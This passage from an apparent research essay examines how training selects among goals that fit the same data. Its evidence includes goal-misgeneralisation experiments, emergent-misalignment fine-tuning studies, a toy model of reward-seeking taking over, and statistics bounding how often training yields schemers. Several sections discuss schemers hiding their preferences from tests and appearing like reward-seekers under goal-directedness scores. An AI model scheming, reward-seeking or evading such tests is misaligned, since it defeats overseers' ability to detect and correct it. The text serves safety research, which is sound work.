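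Varied training might seem to favour a single goal because a patchwork needs a longer description for every new situation. But the number of possible patchworks grows too. Suppose there are n kinds of situation, and in each of them eight different drives would earn full reward, so naming one takes three bits. There are 8ⁿ patchworks, each 3n bits long. Relative to one general goal with a 20-bit description, their total probability is

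8ⁿ × 2^(−3na) / 2^(−20a) = 2^(3n(1−a) + 20a)

At a slope of 1, the patchworks together are about a million times as probable as the general goal, however many situations there are. At 1.1, they are about 65,000 times as probable with 20 situations, but with 200 situations the general goal is about 270 billion times as probable as the patchworks. At 0.9, more variety makes the patchworks even more probable relative to the general goal. So the effect of variety on the prior depends on the slope, which nobody has measured for drives or goals.

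Reward may matter more. When training introduces a new situation, a competent system with a general goal can often work out which action will be rewarded, whereas a system with a patchwork of separate drives has none that fits. Training then strengthens the general goal. This effect is weak if developers reuse a few kinds of reward, since one drive for each kind may be enough.

A patchwork can also make the question "is it a schemer?" badly posed. A system might protect one value strategically when the subject comes up and follow instructions the rest of the time. Researchers could instead ask how probable strategic deception is in each context, without having to classify the whole system. They would then need a prior over behaviour in many contexts, including the rare ones that current measurements miss.

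### A simple world and simple goals

Carlsmith points out that there are no true goals for training to discover. If training favours simple functions only because the world is simple, this leaves little reason to expect simple goals. To favour them anyway, training would have to resemble a person who believes morality has no correct answer but still prefers a simple morality because simple theories tend to be right on other subjects.

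The best reply is that random networks favour simple functions before they have seen any data, so the simplicity of the data can't directly cause the bias. The parameter-function map also doesn't separate weights for beliefs from weights for goals, so a general bias could affect both. But real data may still cause the bias indirectly, because designers keep the components that work well on it, as Teney and colleagues suggest. A component chosen because it suits images and text need not favour simple goals to the same degree.

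A prior that favors the wrong goal is also harder to correct than one that favors a false belief. If a false belief raises a system's loss by 0.01 nats per example, 10,000 examples shift a Bayesian learner's odds against that belief by about 144 bits. Training never penalizes an unintended goal that earns full reward, however long it continues. The prior therefore matters most for goals, where we have the least reason to expect it to be right.

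"Simple" also often means different things in the experiments and in arguments about goals. The experiments measure the LZ complexity of a list of outputs. Carlsmith distinguishes two other senses that are more common in arguments about goals: the length of the network's algorithm when rewritten as ordinary code, and the number of parameters the network uses to encode it. "Win at Go" is a short goal, but a list of an expert's moves in thousands of positions has few repeated patterns for a compression algorithm to find. A system with that goal could therefore look simple in one sense and very complex in another, so a slope per LZ bit does not measure how fast probability falls with the length of a goal.

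### Inferring goals with an explicit prior

Some researchers have tried to define goals directly from behaviour, using an explicit prior. They draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps to predict it. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turned this idea into a calculation in *Agents and Devices*, which describes a device by how it responds to its inputs and an agent by the goal it pursues. A thermostat is a borderline case because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The move-choosing network in the Go program AlphaGo is easier to describe as an agent, since "it wants to win" is much shorter than a list of its weights.

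Their test uses a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. The calculation has four parts.

1. Give "device" and "agent" a prior probability of one half each.
2. Let a device choose its next move from its last move and what is in front of it, which allows about 10¹⁴ different deterministic devices.
3. Let an agent want one of the four balloons, with equal prior probability, and take a best move towards it except for occasional errors. The error rate is unknown, and every rate is equally likely beforehand.
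4. Work out how probable the observed path is under each description, and apply Bayes' rule.

| Path | Favoured description | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 25 steps in circles | Device | About 28 bits |
| Straight to a balloon | Agent | About 10 bits |
| To a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | Agent | About 17 bits |
| 100 random steps | Device | About 4 bits |

The method gets a definite answer because it assumes that every agent is nearly rational, which is the kind of assumption Armstrong and Mindermann call for. A path towards the red balloon therefore can't come from an agent that wants to avoid red balloons but plans against that goal.

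The results also show how much the prior over agents can matter. On one path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another before reaching it. With an agent limited to a single fixed goal, the device description led by about 40 bits. When Orseau and colleagues allowed the agent to change goals, with probability 1/(t + 1) at step t, the agent description led by about 49 bits. This one change to the prior shifted the odds by about 89 bits on the same path. A prior of this kind could accommodate some patchworks of drives, although context-dependent drives would also need rules for when each one takes over.

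The paper also considers a much broader prior that covers every computable device and gives each a weight of 2^(−length). One long device program can simulate every agent, so the evidence any behaviour can give for the agent description is limited to roughly that program's length in bits. Penalizing devices for computing time weakens this limit, but then almost everything may look like an agent, because the agent description's planning is not penalized. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating with a larger penalty for the length of an agent's goal, for example by doubling it. This sets by hand how steeply the prior falls as goals get longer, which a measured prior over goals is supposed to supply.

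### Scoring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how well a goal predicts what a system does, compared with random guessing. For a single decision and a utility function U, which gives the value of each outcome, they consider agents of every level of competence:

π_β(action) ∝ e^(β × expected U)

When β is 0, the agent acts at random, and when β is large, it almost always takes the best action. The score is the average log probability of the system's actions under the best-fitting β, minus the average under random guessing.

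Suppose a mouse can go left or right and moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting agent does the same, and the average log probability it gives the mouse's moves is −0.50. Random guessing gives −0.69, so the score is the difference, 0.19 nats. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always moves away, because β can be negative. Like the pairs in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, the basic score doesn't show whether the mouse loves or hates cheese. MacDermott and colleagues note that adding a sign to the score would fix this.

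The best-fitting goal can also differ from the one that produced the behaviour. In a small grid world, the researchers enlarged the region where an agent earned its reward and calculated the best policy for each version. As the region grew, the true reward narrowed down the agent's behaviour less, because more policies did well on it. The narrower goal of reaching only the nearest rewarded squares still scored highly, because the agent always went to them. An observer would have concluded that the agent's goal covered fewer squares than its reward function did.

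The goal-directedness score depends on which variables the observer chooses. Any deterministic system is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions if the observer allows a flexible enough utility function, so scoring a language model against the text it writes reveals little. If the observer leaves out the variable the system's goal is about, the score may be misleadingly low. The score also covers only the situations the system encounters. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one different move at the start takes them into different parts of the environment.

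One of the paper's theorems suggests that it would be hard to expose a schemer in training with such a score. If an agent's actions can affect a later outcome only through an intermediate variable, the agent scores at least as high for the intermediate variable as for the outcome. A schemer's actions in training may affect its later power only through its training score. It would then appear at least as directed towards its training score as towards power, much like a reward-seeker. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that studying how behaviour changes under interventions might distinguish true goals from ones that merely coincide with them.

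*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) compares two priors over the same policies. The first is uniform. The second comes from drawing a reward function at random and then drawing a policy that is optimal or nearly optimal for it. A policy's goal-directedness score is its probability under the second prior divided by its probability under the first.

Suppose an agent can stay or move in each of two rooms, and each room gives a fixed random reward for every step that ends there. The agent's four policies are to always stay, always move, settle in room A, or settle in room B. Sampling policies uniformly gives each a probability of 25%. If rewards are sampled instead, one room almost certainly gives more than the other, and the best policy is to settle there. The two settling policies then get 50% each and the others get nothing, so the settling policies score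 2 and the others score 0. If the choice is only between settling in A and always staying, the two are equally likely when policies are sampled uniformly, but settling in A is certain when rewards are sampled.

Xu and Rivera also sample sparse rewards, which apply to only a few states or transitions, as a stand-in for simple goals. They describe a definition by the researcher Vanessa Kosoy that instead weights utility functions by their Kolmogorov complexity. Her definition is the closest of these proposals to a simplicity prior over goals, but computing it would require searching over all utility functions and all universal machines.

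Xu and Rivera's practical alternative is to train a classifier to recognise which sampling method produced a policy. In 10,000 small random environments, the most useful clue was whether the policy stayed in the same state. They then fine-tuned copies of the language model Llama-2-7B on mathematics problems, counting errors either on every token or on only a few tokens per sequence. A classifier using the models' internal activity could tell these copies apart, even on a second set of problems. The classifier can therefore detect a difference in training, but the experiment does not establish that counting errors on fewer tokens makes a model more goal-directed, so the link to the theoretical definition remains weak.

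The method of Orseau and colleagues could in principle supply P(G | f) for the four classes of system. A researcher would assign each class a prior, specify how its members act, and update on the behaviour recorded in f. If f covers situations where the classes act differently, the behaviour can outweigh the prior, as it did for the triangle within a few dozen steps. But if f covers only training situations where all four classes act alike, every likelihood ratio is 1, and someone who starts with Carlsmith's 25% for scheming stays at 25%, however precisely P(f) is measured.

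## Training experiments in which several goals fit equally well

Researchers can also estimate the odds of different goals by counting how often training produces each one. They train systems on a task where two or more goals earn the same reward, then place the systems in situations where those goals lead to different actions. The share of systems that pursue each goal reflects all the biases of the training process together, so researchers don't have to measure P(f) first or show that gradient training follows it. The experiments so far involve small game-playing agents and fine-tuned language models.

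### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation, where an agent competently pursues an unintended goal that coincided with the intended one in training. Its best-known example uses CoinRun, a video game in which an agent crosses a level from left to right while avoiding enemies and obstacles. The agent earns a reward only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level.

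The raw score doesn't show whether an agent is seeking the coin or just running right, because an agent that runs right often hits the coin by accident. In a repeat of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it had become better at avoiding monsters and lava.

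Langosco and colleagues found similar behaviour in other games. One rewarded agents for opening chests, each of which used up a key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, and the test reversed this ratio. In the test, the agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless. Collecting keys had never earned any reward, so a means of opening chests had become a goal in itself.

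One agent can also contain two unintended goals. These agents have an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which predicts future reward. In CoinRun, the critic gave the highest value to positions beside the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the wall passable, the actor walked through it in all 114 tests instead of staying where the critic's prediction was highest. Counting agents by goal assumes that each agent has one goal, which isn't quite true even of this simple system.

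Agents were much more likely to go for the coin when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. In a training set of 100,000 levels, as used in *CoinRun*, 2% is 2,000 levels. An agent that simply goes right would miss the coin in roughly 900 of them, so training has many chances to correct it. The prior over goals matters most when goals differ in ways that training never exposes, such as in what a system would do if it could safely disable its oversight.

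### Colour, shape and the random seed

In another of the original experiments, agents learned to reach a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. Langosco and colleagues report that the agents chose the gem 89% of the time. This looks like a measured prior favouring colour over shape, with odds of about eight to one, or three bits.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, showed that an agent's preference for colour over shape can depend on which colours are tested. They built a simpler maze that cut a training run from 40 hours of computing to 40 minutes, and trained over 1,000 agents. In the first experiment, 100 agents differed only in the random seed, which set their initial weights and training mazes. Most of them strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, though several had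 no preference. But when the line was green instead of red, many of the same agents preferred the line.

This seems to happen because computers store yellow as a mixture of red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line through either colour channel. Ramanauskas and Şimşek think agents relying on the green channel preferred the green line, while agents relying on the red channel preferred the gem. On black backgrounds, agents split roughly evenly between a red line and a green line. Which channel an agent used depended on its seed, and the training reward was the same either way.

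The agents were choosing between colour channels, so asking whether they preferred colour or shape was partly the wrong question. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* reports a preference for shape over colour, the opposite of the first result. A prior over goals that uses human categories can change when the experimenters redraw the objects.

Large samples also revealed rare agents. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line and tested each on 11 pairs of objects. Only one agent was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A random sample of 20 of these agents would have had about a 4% chance of including it. But 1 in 512 is not a reliable estimate of how common such agents are, because they found this one by searching the results for anything unusual.

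The random seed also affects which rule a language model learns. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On sentence pairs like those in training, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On pairs that swap subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. The copies had learned different rules that agreed on the familiar pairs.

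### Goals left over from earlier training

All the maze agents described so far started from random weights and learned one task. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* studied agents that learned to reach one coloured shape and then, in many cases, a second one. The researchers offered each of 298 agents every pair from a set of 24 objects and found that values learned in the first stage of training often survived the second, even for features that the second stage never rewarded.

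They explain this with a simple model. Each feature has a value, an object's value is the sum of its features' values, and training on an object changes its features' values until the object's value reaches a target. Suppose the target is 1, all features are equally easy to learn, and every value starts at 0. An agent first learns to reach red crosses, then red diamonds.

| | Red | Cross | Diamond |
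|---|---|---|---|
| After training on red crosses | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| After further training on red diamonds | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Training on red diamonds only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The first stage had already given red half of the required value, so the second stage only had to add the other half, which red and diamond shared. The agent reaches red diamonds as reliably as an agent trained only on red diamonds, but it prefers a blue cross to a blue diamond. Reversing the order of the stages would reverse that preference.

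The full model also lets some features be easier to learn than others, and lets training on one feature affect the value of another. It uses 57 adjustable numbers to describe all 298 agents, each of which has 4.8 million parameters. When the researchers fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the preferences of agents with two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order explains only a small part of the variation. The researchers ran each training sequence with only one random seed, which makes it harder to separate the effect of the sequence from chance.

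### The pretrained model as the prior

Language models enter reinforcement learning with far more history than these agents, and that history is what later training acts on. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, made this exact for a common method in which the model loses some reward for moving away from its pretrained behaviour. The best possible outcome of such training gives an output x the probability

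π*(x) = π₀(x) × e^(r(x)/β) / Z

where π₀(x) is the probability under the pretrained model, r(x) is the reward, β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Two outputs with the same reward keep the odds they had after pretraining. If β is 0.05, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 7.4, or roughly three bits. The distribution of random initial weights doesn't appear in the formula. It can affect the outcome only through its effect on pretraining.

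The formula covers pieces of text, and two goals that lead to the same text in training can still differ elsewhere. Real training may also fail to reach the optimum. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained small models on known mixtures of mathematics datasets, each with a recognisable answer format, and then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers. Nearly every answer soon used a single format, so the mix of formats no longer matched the original proportions.

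The format that was most common at the start did not always become dominant. One model initially gave 62% of its answers in one format and 28% in another, but the second became dominant. When the researchers doubled the amount of pretraining data in the first format, that format became dominant instead, although its answers were initially less accurate. Models with 150 million parameters mostly settled on a format written as computer code, while models with a billion parameters tended to settle on ordinary language. Measuring the starting proportions would not have been enough to predict these outcomes.

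Even without an explicit penalty for moving away, reinforcement learning tends to keep a model near its starting point. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared it with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate supplied answers. Among the solutions to a new task, reinforcement learning favoured those with a small KL divergence from the original model, while supervised fine-tuning could end much further away. The researchers attribute this to the fact that reinforcement learning trains on the model's own outputs, so it can strengthen only what the model already does with some probability. But they measured the divergence on the new task. An intended-goal system and a schemer that behave identically on that task are equally far from the original model by this measure, so the preference for nearby solutions doesn't make either more likely than the other.

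Developers can change this prior by changing the text a model is trained on. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of text about AI systems. Adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced misalignment scores from 45% to 9%, a change of about three bits in the odds. Further training weakened the effect but did not eliminate it. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) found that when two policies earned equal reward, traits instilled earlier largely determined which one became more common.

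### Narrow and general misalignment

The closest study of why a language model learns one solution rather than another concerns emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on harmful material from one narrow field makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) fine-tuned three models, one each on bad medical, financial and sports advice. On questions outside those fields, 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of their answers, respectively, were misaligned.

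Owain Evans, one of the researchers who discovered this effect, told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that his team had asked people in a small survey to predict the outcome, and that they did not expect what the team had found. The survey is a reason to be cautious about any probability for a learned goal that comes only from judgement, including low ones.

Soligo and colleagues (2026) used the effect to study inductive bias. They fine-tuned a chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model could fit this data by learning to give bad advice only about medicine or by learning to behave badly in general. With ordinary fine-tuning, it learned the general solution, giving bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of unrelated ones.

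Producing the narrow solution was surprisingly difficult. The researchers first mixed in good advice from other fields, but the model still became generally misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad. Eliminating the general misalignment took a mixture with twelve times as much good advice as bad, and the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time. What worked was a direct penalty on any change outside medicine:

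total loss = loss on bad medical advice + k × KL divergence from the original model on other subjects

With a large enough k, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. With smaller values, some models also gave no misaligned general answers until the researchers scaled up the changes that fine-tuning had made to them. These models had learned the general solution and the penalty was only suppressing it, so the researchers left them out of the comparison.

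Researchers compared narrow and general solutions in three set-ups. One added a single learned vector to the model's internal signals, and the other two used low-rank adapters (small sets of extra weights) of different sizes. All three changed only layer 24 of the model's 48.

1. **Efficiency.** The researchers scaled each learned change up and down and recorded the loss on the medical training data. The general solution reached a lower loss and usually needed a smaller change to do so.
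2. **Stability.** They mixed random noise into the learned change while keeping its overall size the same. The narrow solution's loss rose faster at every noise level.
3. **Return.** They started from the narrow solution, removed the penalty and continued training. The model went back to the general solution with both the vector and the adapters.

The first two measurements resemble quantities from the work on parameter volume. An efficient solution lies close to the starting weights, and a stable one has more room around it. Here, though, the starting weights are those of the pretrained model, and the measurements show only the direction of the bias. One way to get odds is to assume that the prior over learned changes is a bell curve centred on no change, but nobody knows what standard deviation would describe real fine-tuning. If the narrow solution is a change of size 12 and the general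 one is a change of size 10, the curve's height favours the general solution by 32 bits when the standard deviation is 1, but by only 0.3 bits when it is 10.

The result also depends on how one measures distance. The general solution changed the weights less but changed behaviour more, with about twice the KL divergence from the original model, even on medical questions. A preference for small weight changes would favour the general solution, while the preference for small KL divergence that Shenfeld and colleagues found in reinforcement learning might favour the narrow one. Soligo and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, so reinforcement learning could give a different result.

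The general solution had the lower training loss, so the two solutions did not fit the data equally well. One possible reason is that a narrow model has to identify medical questions and incurs a large loss each time it misses one. Suppose the general model always gives the harmful answer a probability of 50%. The narrow model gives it 52% when it identifies the question as medical, but 0.1% in the 2% of cases where it doesn't. The narrow model's average probability is slightly higher, yet its average loss is 0.78 nats, compared with 0.69 for the general model. Over 6,000 examples, that difference would shift a Bayesian learner's odds towards the general model by more than 700 bits. However, language models are normally very good at identifying medical questions, so it isn't clear why they would make such mistakes.

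If this explanation is right, much of the preference for the general solution comes from the likelihood rather than the prior. The third test suggests the same thing, because training reduces loss and the general solution has lower loss. This matters little for predicting what developers will get but a great deal for measuring a prior, because a change in the data could remove the difference in loss.

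An independent study supports the main result. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, varying the learning-rate schedule in the hope that some runs would settle on a less harmful solution. No run meaningfully reduced broad misalignment without raising the training loss. They also found that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in how harmless its answers were afterwards. So the original model partly determines which questions get harmful answers, and the fine-tuning data determine much of the remaining variation.

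"Misaligned in general" describes a model's answers but doesn't identify its goal. *Position* (2026) found that fine-tuning on harmless preferences, such as unusual aesthetic tastes, made 5.88% of coherent answers misaligned in one experiment and 4.52% in another. Zhang and colleagues also saw broad misalignment after training on the most popular answers from a chemistry forum. Some of the effect may therefore come from the model losing parts of its earlier safety training rather than from adopting a harmful aim.

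### How a rare pattern of reasoning can take over

Narrow and general solutions can also compete in reinforcement learning. A model can learn separate skills for each task, or it can learn to reason about how its work will be scored, which may help on every task. A toy model shows how the winner depends on the starting point and the variety of training. In each environment, the expected reward is

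p × s_R + (1 − p) × s_L

where p is the probability that the model reasons about its reward, s_R is its success rate when it does, and s_L is its success rate when it relies on skills specific to that environment. Training increases p when s_R is higher than s_L, but the increase is slow while p is small, because the model rarely tries this kind of reasoning. Meanwhile, s_L improves with practice. Reward-seeking has to become common before the specific skills catch up.

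Suppose reward-seeking starts with a success rate of 50%, held fixed for now, and the specific skills start at 10%. Suppose also that reward-seeking's share of attempts (p) and the specific skills' success rate (s_L) respond equally fast to training, and that a habit of reward-seeking carries over completely between environments while the specific skills don't carry over at all. If p starts at 1%, reward-seeking reaches half of all attempts before the specific skills catch up only if there are at least about 29 environments. If p starts at 0.1%, it takes about 280. Once reward-seeking is that common, most practice goes into it, so it can improve and keep its lead.

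In this model, ten times as many environments make up for a starting probability ten times lower (a difference of 3.3 bits). Simulations with up to 10,000 different environments also needed more variety when reward-seeking started out rarer. But training changes the starting odds, pushing a pattern towards near-certainty on one side of a threshold and towards extinction on the other, much as it did with the answer formats in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. A small error in the estimated prior could therefore reverse the prediction close to the threshold, but would hardly matter far from it.

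The model's assumptions are very simple, and no one has yet measured these quantities in a real training run. Specific skills often carry over, as arithmetic does, which would help them compete. The model also doesn't distinguish between the two main worries, reward-seekers and schemers, since schemers reason about reward too. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that training might still favour reward-seekers, because the extra reasoning a schemer needs could weaken if training never uses it.

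### From a frequency to a probability

Now suppose a laboratory trains 20 systems in a setting where scheming and the intended goal earn equal reward, and finds no schemers. The true frequency is probably not zero. Laplace's rule of succession gives the probability that the next run will produce a schemer, after k schemers in n runs, as

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

If none of 20 runs produces a schemer, Laplace's rule of succession estimates the frequency of scheming at 1/22, or about 4.5%. That is odds of 21 to 1 against scheming, or 4.4 bits. If the true frequency is q, the probability of seeing no schemers in 20 runs is (1 − q)²⁰. This falls to 5% when q is 13.9%, so the 95% upper bound on the frequency is about 14%.

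| Runs without a schemer | Laplace's rule | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.5% | 13.9% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.03% | 0.1% |

It would take about 3,000 clean runs to show with this confidence that the frequency is below the 0.1% Belrose and Pope suggest. That many runs is affordable with small agents but not with frontier models.

Laplace's rule also has a built-in prior, under which every frequency from 0 to 100% is equally likely before the first run. This applies the principle of indifference to frequencies instead of goals. Someone could instead start from Carlsmith's 25% and decide how many runs that estimate should count as. If it counts as four runs, 20 clean runs reduce it to 1 in 24, or about 4%. If it counts as 40, they reduce it only to 10 in 60, or about 17%. The upper bound doesn't require a prior, but it is a limit rather than a best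 estimate.

Both calculations assume independent runs, but 20 fine-tuning runs from one pretrained model share everything the model learned in pretraining. In the extreme case where the pretrained model completely determines the result, the 20 runs count as one, so Laplace's rule gives 1/3 and the upper bound is 95%. Under the same assumption, four runs from each of five pretrained models count as five runs, which gives 1/7 and a bound of 45%.

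Real runs fall in between. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) compared copies of BERT on sentences designed to defeat a common shortcut. Pairs with the same pretraining seed but different fine-tuning seeds agreed on 88% of the sentences, and pairs that differed in both seeds agreed on 82%. Most of the disagreement therefore came from fine-tuning, but changing the pretraining seed added to it. The experiment varied only the seeds, while developers also vary pretraining data and model size, which might have larger effects.

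It is also easy to count answers when the question calls for counting models. The 26.8% rate for bad medical advice came from 360 misaligned answers out of 1,344, all from one fine-tuned model. It estimates that model's behavior fairly precisely, but provides only one observation of how often fine-tuning produces such a model.

Finally, bounding the frequency of schemers requires a test that can recognise them. Maze agents reveal what they prefer as soon as the objects change, but a schemer has a reason to hide its preferences. If a test catches only half of schemers, the upper bound after 20 clean results doubles to about 28%. If it catches a fifth, the bound is about 70%, and if it catches a tenth, the results give no upper bound below 100%.

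### Which runs are of the same kind

A frequency is useful for predicting a future frontier system only if that system resembles the ones in the sample. Statisticians call the group from which a frequency comes its reference class. A system belongs to many reference classes, and their frequencies can differ widely. A future model could be grouped with all neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, with large pretrained transformers, or with models that understand they are in training. The last class is the most relevant to scheming but has the fewest members.

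Experiments on model organisms, which are systems that AI safety researchers build to exhibit a particular problem, belong in a different class. The essay *three types of model organism* separates natural ones, which come from realistic changes to training, from constructed ones, where researchers directly train in the property they want to study. If researchers try to build 20 schemers and succeed every time, this shows that a model can be a schemer, but not how often ordinary training makes one. Building a model organism can also change the model in unintended ways. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* reports changes in instruction-following and in the consistency of preferences, which make such models less reliable guides to ordinary ones.

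A subtler problem with natural experiments is that their results may not apply to runs with more environments. In the toy model, if reward-seeking starts at 1% and each of 20 runs uses 20 environments, it would fail to take over in every run, and Laplace's rule would give a 4.5% chance that it takes over in the next one. That would be a reasonable estimate for another run with 20 environments. But reward-seeking would almost certainly take over in a run with 200 environments, and nobody could predict that from the 20 runs, or even from a thousand more like them.

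Researchers can reduce the problem by deliberately varying the training conditions and recording how the frequency changes. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) did some of this by fine-tuning eight models on thirteen datasets. Susceptibility to emergent misalignment varied widely and had no clear relationship with model size, which makes it difficult to extrapolate from small models to large ones. However, each combination of model and dataset had only one fine-tuning seed, so some of the variation could be chance. The two-stage maze experiments were better at predicting the results of new kinds of training, but they used a world with only a few colours and shapes, and the researchers already knew which features to measure.

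Until someone finds a relationship that holds as models grow, using a frequency means judging how likely it is to carry over to larger models. Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance that a future system is the same kind as the models in the 20 clean runs, and would put the probability of scheming at 25% if it is not. Their combined estimate is about 15%. Another 980 clean runs of the same kind would reduce it only to about 12.5%, because nearly all of the remaining probability comes from the case where the runs are irrelevant.
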